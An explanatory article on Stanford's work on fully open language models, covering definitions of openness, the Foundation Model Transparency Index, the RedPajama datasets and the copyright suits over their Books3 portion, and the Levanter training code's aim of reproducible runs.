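# Fully open language model development at Stanford, from RedPajama to Marin

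## What "fully open" means and what it adds to open weights

A language model is fully open if its developers publish its training data (or the means to rebuild it), training code and training records along with its trained parameters. Most models called "open" are only open-weight, which means that anyone can download the parameters but the developer keeps the rest private. Researchers at Stanford University have helped build fully open models since 2023. They began with the RedPajama datasets and the Levanter training software, and since May 2025 they have worked through Marin, an "open lab" that finished pretraining a 535-billion-parameter model in November 2026.

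Whether it matters that a developer publishes more than the weights depends on what outsiders can do with each item, which is easier to see if you know roughly how a model is made.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values.

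Developers start by gathering text from web crawls, code repositories, books and scientific papers. They then strip out the markup, discard pages they judge poor, remove duplicates and decide how much of the training set each source should make up. They end up with the raw datasets, the code that processed them and a tokenized training set.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program feeds this text through the model in batches, compares the predicted next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. The measure of error is the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

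$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and lower is better. A configuration file fixes the size of the model, the order of the data and the size of the adjustments (the learning rate). As the run goes on, the program writes a log of the loss and every so often saves a copy of the weights, a checkpoint. Near the end, in the cooldown, developers lower the learning rate and often add better data. They end up with a base model, which continues text competently but does not reliably follow instructions.

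Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, ratings of its answers, and problems whose answers a program can check. This produces more datasets, code and checkpoints. To evaluate the model, they run it on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. The artefacts from evaluation are the questions, the exact prompts, the scoring code and the model's raw output. A developer can publish any combination of these artefacts, so calling a model "open" doesn't specify which ones are available.

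### Four degrees of access and one test question

Suppose a benchmark contains this problem: "A ferry takes 14 cars on each crossing and makes 9 crossings a day. How many cars does it carry in a week?" A model correctly answers 882. It may have worked out the answer, or it may have reproduced a solution that appeared with the problem in its training data. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data contamination, and it inflates scores. How well can an outsider tell which happened?

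Many models are available only through an interface, such as a chat window or a paid API. The outsider can ask questions and read the answers. She can change 14 cars to 16, which makes the right answer 1,008, and if the model still answers 882, memorisation is the obvious explanation. A correct answer to the altered problem doesn't show that the original was absent from the training data, because the model could have been trained on it and also be good at multiplication. The developer may also swap the model behind the interface between tests, so the outsider may be unable to repeat her experiment.

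Open weights give her a copy that nobody can alter or withdraw. She can run it as often as she likes, retrain it, and read the probability it assigns to every token. For a finer test, she computes the loss on the exact wording of the ferry problem and on several paraphrases. If the loss were 0.4 on the original and about 1.9 on the paraphrases, for example, the model would be giving a typical token a probability of about 67% in the original and 15% in the paraphrases, and that exact wording would probably have been in the training data. A related test checks a whole benchmark. If the questions were published in an arbitrary order, a model that never trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Both tests give only statistical grounds for suspicion. They can miss a translated or reworded copy, stock phrasing can cause false positives, and neither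 test shows where a copy came from.

With a fully open model, she can search the training data for the ferry problem, or for any dozen consecutive words of it. If she finds a match, she can identify the document, count the copies and work out when in the run they came up. She can then load the checkpoints from just before and just after that point. If the model failed the problem before and solved it afterwards, while its performance on similar problems did not change, that is strong evidence of memorisation. The cleanest test would be to delete the document and train again. Published code and data make that possible in principle, though the cost of computing will usually confine it to small models. Searching for exact words will miss a paraphrase. Developers also often train on text that another company's model generated, and the ferry problem may have been in that model's training data,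 which nobody outside the company can search.

Open development, which Marin practices, means publishing plans, runs and failures while the work is under way. This can reveal benchmark contamination that leaves no text in the training data. Suppose the developers train twenty variants and keep the one with the best benchmark score. The benchmark has then shaped the model through selection, even though none of its questions is in the data. An outsider could see this from the public record of all twenty runs, but not from the winning model and its training set alone. Outsiders could also object to a dubious data source before training starts, when it is still easy to change.

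### Where the definitions disagree about data

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard list of approved open-source software licences, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, after a two-year process that its director called difficult (BigDATAwire, 2024). Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must supply what people need to modify it: the parameters, the complete code for processing data and training, and "Data Information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must list public data and where to find it, list data that third parties provide or sell, and describe the origin and processing of data that cannot be shared.

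*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires only descriptions and listings of the training data. In the answers published alongside it, the Initiative goes further and says developers must share any training data that others may freely copy and reshare. It still allows developers to withhold some data, because medical records are private, some laws permit training on a text but not redistributing it, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The Initiative also believes that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Volunteers who worked on the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important for *modifying* a system than the data itself.

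That last argument is reasonable for modification, since people who adapt a model mostly train it further on their own data, but it is much weaker for study. If the ferry problem is in a licensed collection of school textbooks, a careful description of the collection will raise the outsider's suspicion, but she will have no text to search.

The Linux Foundation's framework uses a different standard. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness, meaning which artefacts a developer releases, from openness, meaning whether the licences allow free use. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final parameters and some documentation. Class II adds the code for training and evaluation, and Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the preprocessing code and the intermediate checkpoints. The formal version, LF AI & Data's *The Model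 Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), requires a Class I developer to provide either the datasets or links to the raw data along with the preprocessing code, but it allows any licence on the data. A critic in the Initiative's forum thread *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* objected that even the top class therefore does not guarantee anyone the right to reuse the data.

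On 4 August 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough*, in which its director, James Landay, set HAI's own standard at the framework's "Open Science" class. The article describes this as releasing the code, the tooling and the training data, "or a thoroughly documented, auditable account of it". The framework's text contains no such alternative, and adding it moves HAI's standard back towards the Initiative's position. How much this weakens the standard depends on what "auditable" means. If an auditor could run a search on request, the outsider could get an answer to the ferry question but would have to trust the auditor.

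| | Open Source AI Definition | Framework, Class I | HAI's bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Description and listings; the Initiative's answers add that freely shareable data must be shared | The datasets, or links to raw data plus preprocessing code | The data, or an auditable account of it |
| Licence on released data | Terms the Initiative approves | Any, or none | Not specified |
| Training and preprocessing code | Required | Required | Required |
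| Intermediate checkpoints | Optional | Required | Required, if Class I applies in full |
| Evaluation code and data | Optional | Required, except widely available benchmarks | Required, if Class I applies in full |

The Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't match any one of the framework's classes, though the initiative's checklist draws it as a bar across them. The definition requires preprocessing code, which the framework requires only in Class I, but not evaluation results, which the framework requires even in Class III. Checking for contamination takes both the training data and the test set, and a developer can satisfy the definition while withholding part of the training data and a private test set.

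HAI's standard also includes a real way for outside researchers to contribute to the work, which the other two lack and which is a step towards open development. The vocabulary is still unsettled, however. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) lists the meaning of open source in AI as unresolved, records that the Initiative's definition "did not gain support", and favours looking at each component separately. That approach seems right for checking claims about a model, because the list of released artefacts is more useful than the label.

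### What developers disclose

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), a group within HAI, studies large models that others adapt to many uses. Its director is Percy Liang, an associate professor of computer science. On his page, *Percy Liang*, he directs prospective research collaborators to the Marin community. The research questions he lists there include how to weight multiple datasets in training and how to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. Outsiders cannot properly study either question on a model whose data is secret.

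CRFM is also one of the groups behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, along with researchers at MIT and Princeton. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each sufficient disclosure. Liang is a co-author, so he helps grade companies on transparency while building models that compete on openness, though the team publishes the report behind each company's score, which readers can check. The companies averaged 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop came from changes to the index, because the team kept only 9 indicators unchanged and deliberately made several others stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

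Companies disclose the least about training data. On the five indicators for data properties, which cover matters such as size, languages and whether an outsider could replicate the dataset, the companies averaged 15%, and eight scored zero. Only IBM released code that lets third parties train and run its model. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with its tests. The ferry question had no official answer for any of the flagship models, which date from May 2025 or earlier.

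A company can release a model's weights and still disclose little else about it. Five of the 13 companies assessed in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) released the weights of their flagship models. These five outscored the rest on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Those last three make some of the most widely used downloadable models.

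A high score is also weaker evidence of openness than it looks, because the Index measures disclosure rather than release. One indicator is met if a third party has direct access to the data, even if the public can't search it. For some others, a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks a figure and naming who has it. The Index excludes academic and non-profit developers, so most of the projects that publish everything have no score.

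### Earlier fully open projects

Several such projects came before Marin:

- BLOOM (2022), from the BigScience research collaboration, was a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model released with its code and training logs and with access to much of its corpus.
- Pythia (2023), from the research group EleutherAI, was a family of models in a range of sizes that all trained on the same public data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each.
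- LLM360 (2023) released two models, Amber and CrystalCoder, with their data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints.
- OLMo (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, came with its code, logs and checkpoints, and with Dolma, the dataset behind it.

When the Open Source Initiative's volunteers tested their definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were among those that failed. BLOOM fell short because its licence restricts some uses, and White and colleagues class it as "source-available" for the same reason. One contributor to the forum thread on the draft definition cited OLMo as proof that real models could meet a definition that required the data. OLMo does prove this, but it leaves open whether models built under that constraint can keep up with models built without it, which is the Initiative's worry about a niche.

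White and colleagues list five properties of open models that bring both benefits and risks: more people have access, users can customise the model more deeply, they can run and adapt it on their own machines, the developer cannot take it back, and the developer cannot monitor its use. Releasing the weights is enough to produce all five. Publishing the data and code as well lets readers learn how to build another model, but makes a downloaded model no harder to recall. People usually assess these risks by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds compared with what is already available. For a fully open model, that includes every open-weight model people can download today, some of them more capable. The model itself might therefore add almost no risk, while the published data and code might still add some.

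## RedPajama: rebuilding LLaMA's training data, 2023 to 2024

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models that were unusually strong for their size. Researchers could obtain the weights for non-commercial use only. Meta's paper described each of the seven sources of training text in about a paragraph, but the company did not release the text or the code used to prepare it. RedPajama was an attempt to rebuild the dataset from that description and release it for free. It is also a rough test of the Open Source Initiative's view that a good enough description can substitute for the data, although Meta did not write its description to meet such a standard.

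Together AI, then called Together, announced the RedPajama dataset on 17 April 2023. The company rents out computing power for training and running models, and it wanted an open model that businesses could use. It chose to reproduce LLaMA partly because Meta had trained the 7-billion-parameter version for much longer than was usual at that size, and because a model that small runs on many consumer graphics cards.

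### Together and Stanford

In its launch post, Together credits two Stanford groups, CRFM and Hazy Research (led by the computer scientist Christopher Ré), along with Ontocord.ai and a laboratory at ETH Zurich, but does not specify what each contributed. CRFM's work is most visible in the evaluation, because the RedPajama team scored its models with HELM, CRFM's benchmark suite.

Percy Liang, CRFM's director, and Ré also co-founded Together. At the launch, VentureBeat's *RedPajama replicates LLaMA to build open source, state-of-the-art LLMs* named Ré as a co-founder. The later paper on the datasets, *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024), lists Liang, Ré and its second author, Daniel Fu, under both Together AI and Stanford, and its acknowledgements include a grant from Stanford HAI. RedPajama was Together's project, with Stanford researchers taking part, and Together hosted the results.

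### Seven sources and a list of guesses

The first dataset, RedPajama-V1, has about 1.2 trillion tokens. Weber and colleagues published a list of the points where Meta's description was too vague to follow, together with what they did instead.

| Source | Tokens | What the team listed as unclear | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 878 billion | Which crawls; how the quality classifier worked; its cut-off | One crawl a year from 2019 to 2023; its own classifier; a cut-off that matched Meta's token count |
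| C4 (web pages, already cleaned) | 175 billion | Nothing | Took the existing English version |
| GitHub (code) | 59 billion | The quality filters | Wrote its own |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 28 billion | Nothing | Followed the description |
| Books | 26 billion | The method of removing duplicates | Used SimHash, which gives similar texts similar fingerprints |
| Wikipedia | 24 billion | Which copy | The copy of 20 March 2023 |
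| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 20 billion | Nothing | Followed the description |

Most of the guesswork was in the largest source, web pages from Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the web and publishes the results free. The team ran five of its crawls through CCNet, an existing program that removes duplicates and scores each page with a small language model trained on Wikipedia. The score is the page's perplexity, $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the model's loss on that page, so text that resembles Wikipedia scores low. CCNet sorts pages by this score into a head, a middle and a tail, and the team discarded the tail.

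Meta had then applied a second filter, a classifier that favoured pages resembling those Wikipedia cites as references, but its paper gave no details. The RedPajama team extracted 38 million web addresses from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages and trained a simple classifier on the individual words in them. The team discarded every page that scored below 0.25, because that cut-off left about as many tokens as Meta had reported. The contents could still differ from Meta's, because two classifiers trained on different samples can each keep 878 billion tokens and disagree about many pages.

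RedPajama also differs from LLaMA's data in ways that Meta's vagueness doesn't explain. Weber and colleagues report that Meta's crawls dated from 2017 to 2020, but three of RedPajama's date from 2021 to 2023. They also list the Wikipedia copy as an uncertainty, although elsewhere they give Meta's dates for it, June to August 2022. These choices affect contamination. If someone posted the ferry problem on a website in 2022, RedPajama's web pages could contain it, but LLaMA's were collected too early. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly check the data against common benchmarks.

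The smaller sources needed less invention:

- For GitHub, the team kept only projects under three permissive licences, as Meta had. It then dropped files with any line over 1,000 characters, an average line over 100 characters, too few letters and digits, or an extension missing from a fixed list.
- For arXiv, it kept the LaTeX source files, expanded the authors' macros, and removed preambles, comments and bibliographies.
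- For Stack Exchange, it kept the 28 largest sites, stripped the HTML, and placed the answers after each question in order of score.
- For Wikipedia, it used a version already stripped of links and formatting.

Together published the processing code with the data, so anyone can check these steps. On the day of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison learned a good deal about the dataset from the public list of its 2,084 files, without downloading the full 2.67 terabytes (*What's in the RedPajama-Data-1T LLM training set*, Willison, 2023).

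### Training on Summit

RedPajama would be a good copy of LLaMA's training data if a model trained on it performed like LLaMA. Together began with an easier comparison, training a model with the architecture and tokenizer of Pythia-7B on RedPajama instead of the Pile, the older EleutherAI dataset used for Pythia. Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023), published a week after the dataset's launch, reports that the new model averaged 0.416 over 16 sets of tasks on HELM, against 0.400 for Pythia, and the company concluded that RedPajama was better than the Pile.

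Those two numbers don't establish that, because the new model had by then been trained on 440 billion tokens and Pythia on only 300 billion. At 300 billion the two were about level. The same post gives a better argument for RedPajama. Pythia had finished training, whereas the new model was still training at a high learning rate, and models usually improve as the rate comes down. Matching a finished model after 30% of the planned tokens is a good sign, though it doesn't measure how much the data helped.

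The RedPajama-INCITE models came in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters, each with a base version and versions tuned to follow instructions. The team trained them on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with time from a US government programme called INCITE. Summit's IBM processors could not run current versions of the standard training software, so team members had to recompile it from source. The 7-billion-parameter run used 3,072 graphics processors to train 128 copies of the model in parallel, with each copy spread across 24 processors. Slow connections between the machines prevented the team from using many more.

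The graphics processors, NVIDIA V100s, were also old enough to cause a numerical problem. Developers do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. Newer chips offer a 16-bit format called bf16 that covers a very wide range of sizes, but the V100 has only fp16, whose range is much narrower. If the computed adjustment for a weight is 0.00000001, for example, fp16 rounds it to zero and the weight doesn't move. The standard remedy, loss scaling, multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the adjustments, then divides the adjustments by the same factor. A factor of 1,024 turns the small number into roughly 0.00001, which fp16 can hold. Even with loss scaling, the team had to set a lower learning rate than Meta's to keep the runs stable.

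The 3-billion-parameter model read 800 billion tokens and beat open models of similar size, with 0.406 on HELM against 0.377 for Pythia-2.8B, which had read far less text. The larger model read just over a trillion tokens. Weber and colleagues tested it on HELM and on eight tasks from EleutherAI's evaluation suite:

| Model | HELM average | EleutherAI suite average |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.492 | 0.686 |
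| LLaMA-7B | 0.472 | 0.688 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.441 | 0.716 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B, base | 0.431 | 0.688 |
| Pythia-7B | 0.400 | 0.639 |

In the fair comparison, between base models, RedPajama trails LLaMA by 4.1 points on HELM. Weber and colleagues write that the model lags only on tasks scored by comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers. Their task-by-task scores only partly support this. Four such tasks account for nearly three-fifths of the gap, but LLaMA also leads on ten of the other twelve tasks, and its average lead across all twelve is about 2.2 points.

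The tie on EleutherAI's suite is misleading too. LLaMA leads on six of the eight tasks but loses badly on one, a set of easy science questions where it scored 53% against RedPajama's 69%. Without that task, LLaMA is about 2.4 points ahead. The odd score may well reflect how the test handled LLaMA rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. Readers can see these differences only because the team published the individual scores.

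Weber and colleagues offer two explanations for the shortfall. Training in fp16 forced the lower learning rate, and the data was probably not the same as Meta's. Both are plausible, but one training run can't separate them. A third possible explanation, which they don't discuss, is that the 7-billion-parameter run used Pythia's architecture instead of LLaMA's. OpenLLaMA, an outside reproduction that combined RedPajama's data with LLaMA's architecture, is a cleaner test. The INCITE models do show that a skilled team can get close to LLaMA using a description like the one Meta published, but can't then tell how much of the remaining difference is due to the data.

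### RedPajama-V2: publish the web and let users filter it

Later in 2023 the team stopped copying other developers' data recipes. Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* explains that every language model developer has to do the slow, expensive work of turning raw web text into a usable dataset. Published datasets normally contain only the pages that passed one team's filters. RedPajama-V2 contains nearly all the pages, with measurements for much of the data, so that users can choose what to keep.

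The team took all 84 Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to April 2023 and kept pages in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. This produced 113 billion documents with more than 100 trillion tokens. The team computed 46 quality signals for each document in the head and middle portions, which contain about 50 trillion tokens. About 30 trillion of those tokens remain once a user removes the duplicates.

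Some signals, such as the share of words in capitals or of lines that end in an ellipsis, measure how much a document resembles ordinary prose. Others measure repetition, count words from a blocklist of obscenities, or estimate how closely the text resembles Wikipedia or books. The signals include those used by well-known filters, so a user can rebuild a dataset like C4 by applying its rules to the stored values. The team also published fingerprints for finding near-duplicates at several levels of similarity.

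A filter can be as simple as two of these signals and two thresholds. Take the word count, $w(d)$, and the share of a document's characters that belong to its most frequent two-word phrase, $r(d)$. A user might keep document $d$ only if

$$w(d) \geq 50 \quad \text{and} \quad r(d) \leq 0.20.$$

A recipe of 400 words and 2,000 letters uses "olive oil" ten times. That is 80 letters, so $r = 0.04$ and the filter keeps the recipe. A shop's listing page has 300 words and 1,500 letters, with "buy now" beside each of 60 products. That is 360 letters, so $r = 0.24$ and the filter removes the page. It also removes a page containing only the ferry problem, because 23 words is below the minimum. If the user is building a model for arithmetic, she can lower the minimum to 20 to recover that page, but she will also let in many menus and photo captions. She can select documents using the stored signals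 and then download them, without processing the raw text again.

### Testing the filters

To test whether the choice of filter matters, Weber and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their training data. The main experiment used 19 models, each with 468 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Fourteen were trained on versions of RedPajama-V2, and five on other web datasets or the Common Crawl portion of V1. The team averaged scores across a range of benchmarks, ranked the datasets task by task so that no single benchmark could dominate, and measured perplexity on Paloma, a collection of text from many domains. Below, "fuzzy" deduplication means removing near-copies as well as exact ones, and the Gopher rules are filters that DeepMind published with its Gopher model.

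| Training data | Average score | Rank score (higher is better) | Perplexity on Paloma (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, the data behind Falcon | 37.9 | 0.650 | 32.8 |
| V2, one crawl, fuzzy deduplication and all Gopher rules | 37.6 | 0.700 | 34.5 |
| FineWeb, from Hugging Face | 36.5 | 0.644 | 33.6 |
| V2, one crawl, unfiltered | 36.4 | 0.594 | 31.1 |
| C4 | 35.8 | 0.472 | 39.5 |
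| V1, Common Crawl portion | 35.6 | 0.461 | 31.5 |
| V2, nine crawls, fuzzy deduplication and C4's rules | 35.3 | 0.517 | 54.2 |

The Gopher rules generally helped, but removing exact duplicates did not. Two methods of selecting pages that resemble good text performed equally well. The ranking of the datasets also depended on the measure used. The unfiltered crawl gave the lowest (best) perplexity on Paloma of any dataset in the experiment, probably because filters remove some of the variety that Paloma contains.

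Weber and colleagues' claim that different filters lead to "wildly different model performance" seems too strong. The average benchmark scores of the fourteen V2 models range only from 35.3 to 37.6, and there were no repeated runs to show how much of that difference is luck. Some of the benchmarks were also too hard for models this small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, the scores ran from 24.4% to 27.0%.

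A second experiment trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. The model trained on RefinedWeb averaged 52.0, compared with 50.0 for V2 with the full Gopher rules and 47.9 for V2 with only the Gopher rules about natural language. Weber and colleagues treat the last two scores as evidence for the full set of rules, but those two datasets also differed in the classifier and in whether C4's rules applied. The experiments show that an outsider can turn V2 into a competitive dataset without crawling the web, although RefinedWeb had the higher average score at both model sizes.

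Other developers quickly adopted the data. Weber and colleagues name Apple's OpenELM, Snowflake's Arctic, Salesforce's XGen and the Allen Institute's OLMo among the models that drew on it. OLMo's dataset, Dolma, took its arXiv and Stack Exchange text from V1. SlimPajama is a cleaned and deduplicated version of V1 with 627 billion tokens, and another dataset, Zyda, refined it further. Any flaws in V1 could therefore pass into later datasets and the models trained on them. The team admits that it did not analyse the data for personal information. Researchers who audit open datasets have since looked for private and illegal material in several of them, though copyright caused problems sooner.

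### The books

LLaMA's sources included Books3, a collection of books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for pirated books. EleutherAI had included Books3 in the Pile. The RedPajama team copied Books3, removed near-duplicates and published it in the books portion of V1, along with out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. Together's launch post called this portion "a corpus of open books", but the dataset's Hugging Face page named Books3 on the day of release.

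Hugging Face's separate copy of Books3 was taken down in October 2023 over reported copyright infringement. The RedPajama team also withdrew its copy "due to copyright issues", according to Weber and colleagues. A stray copy of the project's documentation, *RedPajama-Data*, on a public index of Python software still lists the Books3 licence among the terms users must follow.

The team's Project Gutenberg subset contains only about two billion words, so most of the 26 billion tokens of books must have been Books3. The INCITE models almost certainly trained on those books, since the 7-billion-parameter run was already under way in April 2023. The withdrawal means that nobody can now rebuild those models from the official download, but it did not affect copies that other people already had. The dataset had more than 190,000 downloads between April and October 2023, according to the novelist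 Darius James and three other writers who are suing Together (James, Brown and colleagues, *First Amended Complaint*, 2026).

### The lawsuits

At least five American lawsuits involve RedPajama.

| Defendant | Connection to RedPajama | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Assembled and published it | Amended complaint filed on 20 April 2026 |
| Snowflake | Allegedly trained on it | Complaint filed in November 2025 |
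| Apple | Disclosed that it had used it | Complaint filed on 5 September 2025 |
| Databricks and MosaicML | Allegedly used it to develop models | Court refused to dismiss a further claim on 21 April 2026; case still listed in August |
| NVIDIA | Allegedly used it to develop models | Court let most claims proceed in May 2026 |

No court has yet decided in any of these rulings whether anyone infringed. They settle only whether the writers have alleged enough to continue.

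Public documentation of training data made several of the suits easier to bring. James and colleagues build their case against Together largely from the company's blog posts, paper and licence notice, and an archived copy of the dataset's page. The writers suing Apple cite its statement that it used RedPajama, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025). James also sued the chip company Cerebras over the Pile. He relies on a sentence from Cerebras's own research article, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Book author Darius James goes on offensive v. shadow libraries* (2026).

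Publishing a dataset also exposes a developer to liability that it would mostly avoid by keeping the data secret. A company that copies books to train a model may be liable for its own copying, which is direct infringement. If it then offers the books for download, it has distributed them and may also be liable for contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping others to copy. James and colleagues make both claims. In two 2025 rulings, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, judges in California treated training as potentially transformative, which favours fair use. That reasoning seems unlikely to protect someone who gives the books away.

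But secrecy has not protected developers reliably. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California first dismissed a claim by writers that Databricks had infringed copyright in developing its DBRX models, because it lacked factual support. Secrecy delayed the claim, but the writers then obtained evidence from the company through the court process and tried again. Breyer's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026) let the claim proceed even though the writers did not allege that their books were in DBRX's final training data. Alleging copying during development was enough at this stage, though Breyer noted that Databricks might still win.

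The largest payment so far came from Anthropic, which had not published its training data. It had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, and on 20 July 2026 a judge gave final approval to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. The settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The same court had accepted Anthropic's training on lawfully bought books as fair use, so the company was paying for how it obtained the pirated ones. OpenAI, Midjourney and Suno had not published their training data either, and they were also sued. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 American copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August 2026.

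These cases can't show how often secrecy works, because a developer that successfully hid its use of pirated books would not appear among them. Publishing a dataset probably raises the chance of a suit, and it adds the claims about distribution. But how much a developer stands to lose seems to depend more on where it got the data than on whether it published the data. Most of RedPajama's legal risk comes from the decision to include Books3, a pirated collection that made up about 2% of its tokens. The risk may also extend to the web text in V2, because James and colleagues want to represent the owners of any registered work in the "RedPajama datasets".

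Together is the only defendant in the suit. The launch post listed Stanford's groups as partners, but the complaint refers only to unnamed others who may have taken part.

The NVIDIA case makes it less certain that a developer can avoid the claims about distribution by publishing instructions for rebuilding a dataset instead of the files. The writers suing NVIDIA object to scripts in its software that allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement. In its defense, NVIDIA cited a recent Supreme Court decision about internet providers and piracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit*. Judge Jon Tigar allowed the claims of direct and contributory infringement to continue. He dismissed a third claim, that NVIDIA was responsible for infringement it could control and profited from, but let the writers amend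 it, as Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) records. If the contributory claim succeeds at trial, publishing a script that fetches pirated books could make a developer liable even if it never hosts a copy.

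## Levanter: training code that gives the same result twice

The RedPajama team could not work out why its 7-billion-parameter model fell short of LLaMA, partly because it had only one full run to examine. CRFM had begun working on such problems in 2021 with Mistral, a codebase for training language models that is unrelated to the French company of the same name. The group used Mistral to train ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-2, five Small (124 million parameters) and five Medium (355 million). Within each size, every copy started from a different random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run.

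Stanford CRFM (2021) trained all ten models for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and saved 610 checkpoints of each. The team also published the logs, including those of failed runs. The checkpoints totaled 22 terabytes, so the first public release contained only a small subset, and the team offered, half joking, to mail the rest on hard drives.

### What the seeds showed

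Many of the early runs crashed because numbers in the model's attention step, which works out how much each earlier token matters, grew too large for fp16. The crashes came at different points in different runs and were worse in the larger models. Changing the learning rate and other settings didn't help. RedPajama later had the opposite problem with fp16, with numbers that were too small.

The team found the remedy by reading other groups' code. A library that EleutherAI's GPT-Neo was built on switched to 32-bit arithmetic for this operation by default. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM did the same and also scaled the numbers down more in deeper layers. Stanford CRFM adopted both fixes and complained that other groups could run into the same problem because papers left out such details. This is a good argument for releasing training code. Even with the fixes, some runs needed noticeably lower loss-scaling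 factors than others, and the team could not say what this meant for the finished models.

Other researchers used the ten models to test whether networks trained the same way develop similar neurons. A neuron is one small unit of a network, and its activation is a number that varies with the text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran the models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron with the most closely correlated activations in each of the other four models of the same size. They then subtracted a baseline, the highest correlation with a randomly scrambled version of the same layers, and called the neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. Only 1.27% of the neurons in a Medium model (1,253 of 98,304) were universal, compared with 4.16% in a Small one. Universal neurons usually had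 a clear role, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma.

The saved checkpoints let researchers track how this developed during training. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* that the share of matched neurons in the Small models rose from 4.74% at 100,000 steps to 5.71% at 300,000. They compared the models two at a time, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those given earlier.

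Low overlap between single neurons doesn't prove that the models compute different things, since two networks can spread the same calculation over different units. But the models' predictions also vary with the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions of models with different seeds first grow more alike, then diverge sharply, then slowly converge again in all but the smaller models.

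### Why the same code gives different results

The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Two developers who use the same seed, code and data will usually still get different models, because computers round after every addition, and the rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added.

In fp16, for example, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart: 2,048, 2,050, 2,052. The sum 2,048 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds down to 2,048. So

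$$(2048 + 1) + 1 \to 2048 + 1 \to 2048, \qquad\text{but}\qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) \to 2048 + 2 \to 2050.$$

Training software normally computes long sums at higher precision, which makes the discrepancies much smaller but doesn't remove them. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the eighth digit can grow until the two runs have visibly different losses.

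The order of additions changes from run to run because a graphics processor runs thousands of threads at once, and in some operations each thread adds its result to a shared total when it finishes. OpenXLA, the project behind the XLA compiler, describes a second cause. XLA turns a model's code into instructions for the chip. Before a program starts, it times several versions of an operation on the chip and keeps the fastest. The versions add in different orders, and a slightly warmer chip can change which is fastest. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* also warns that, by default, the computed adjustments can differ slightly between runs even with a fixed seed.

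Interruptions can also change the result. Kilaru and Hall (2025) explain in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* that Stanford's team trains mainly on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and saves money by renting machines that Google can take back at any time. If a program restarts with the right weights but loses its place in the data, it will train a different model.

### How Levanter repeats a run

CRFM released Levanter in June 2023. *Levanter*, by Hall, Zhou and Liang, describes training code designed to be easy to read, to run well on many chips, and to be bitwise deterministic, meaning that a repeated run produces exactly the same bits. They built it on JAX, a numerical computing library, because JAX handled TPUs well and gave them close control over random numbers.

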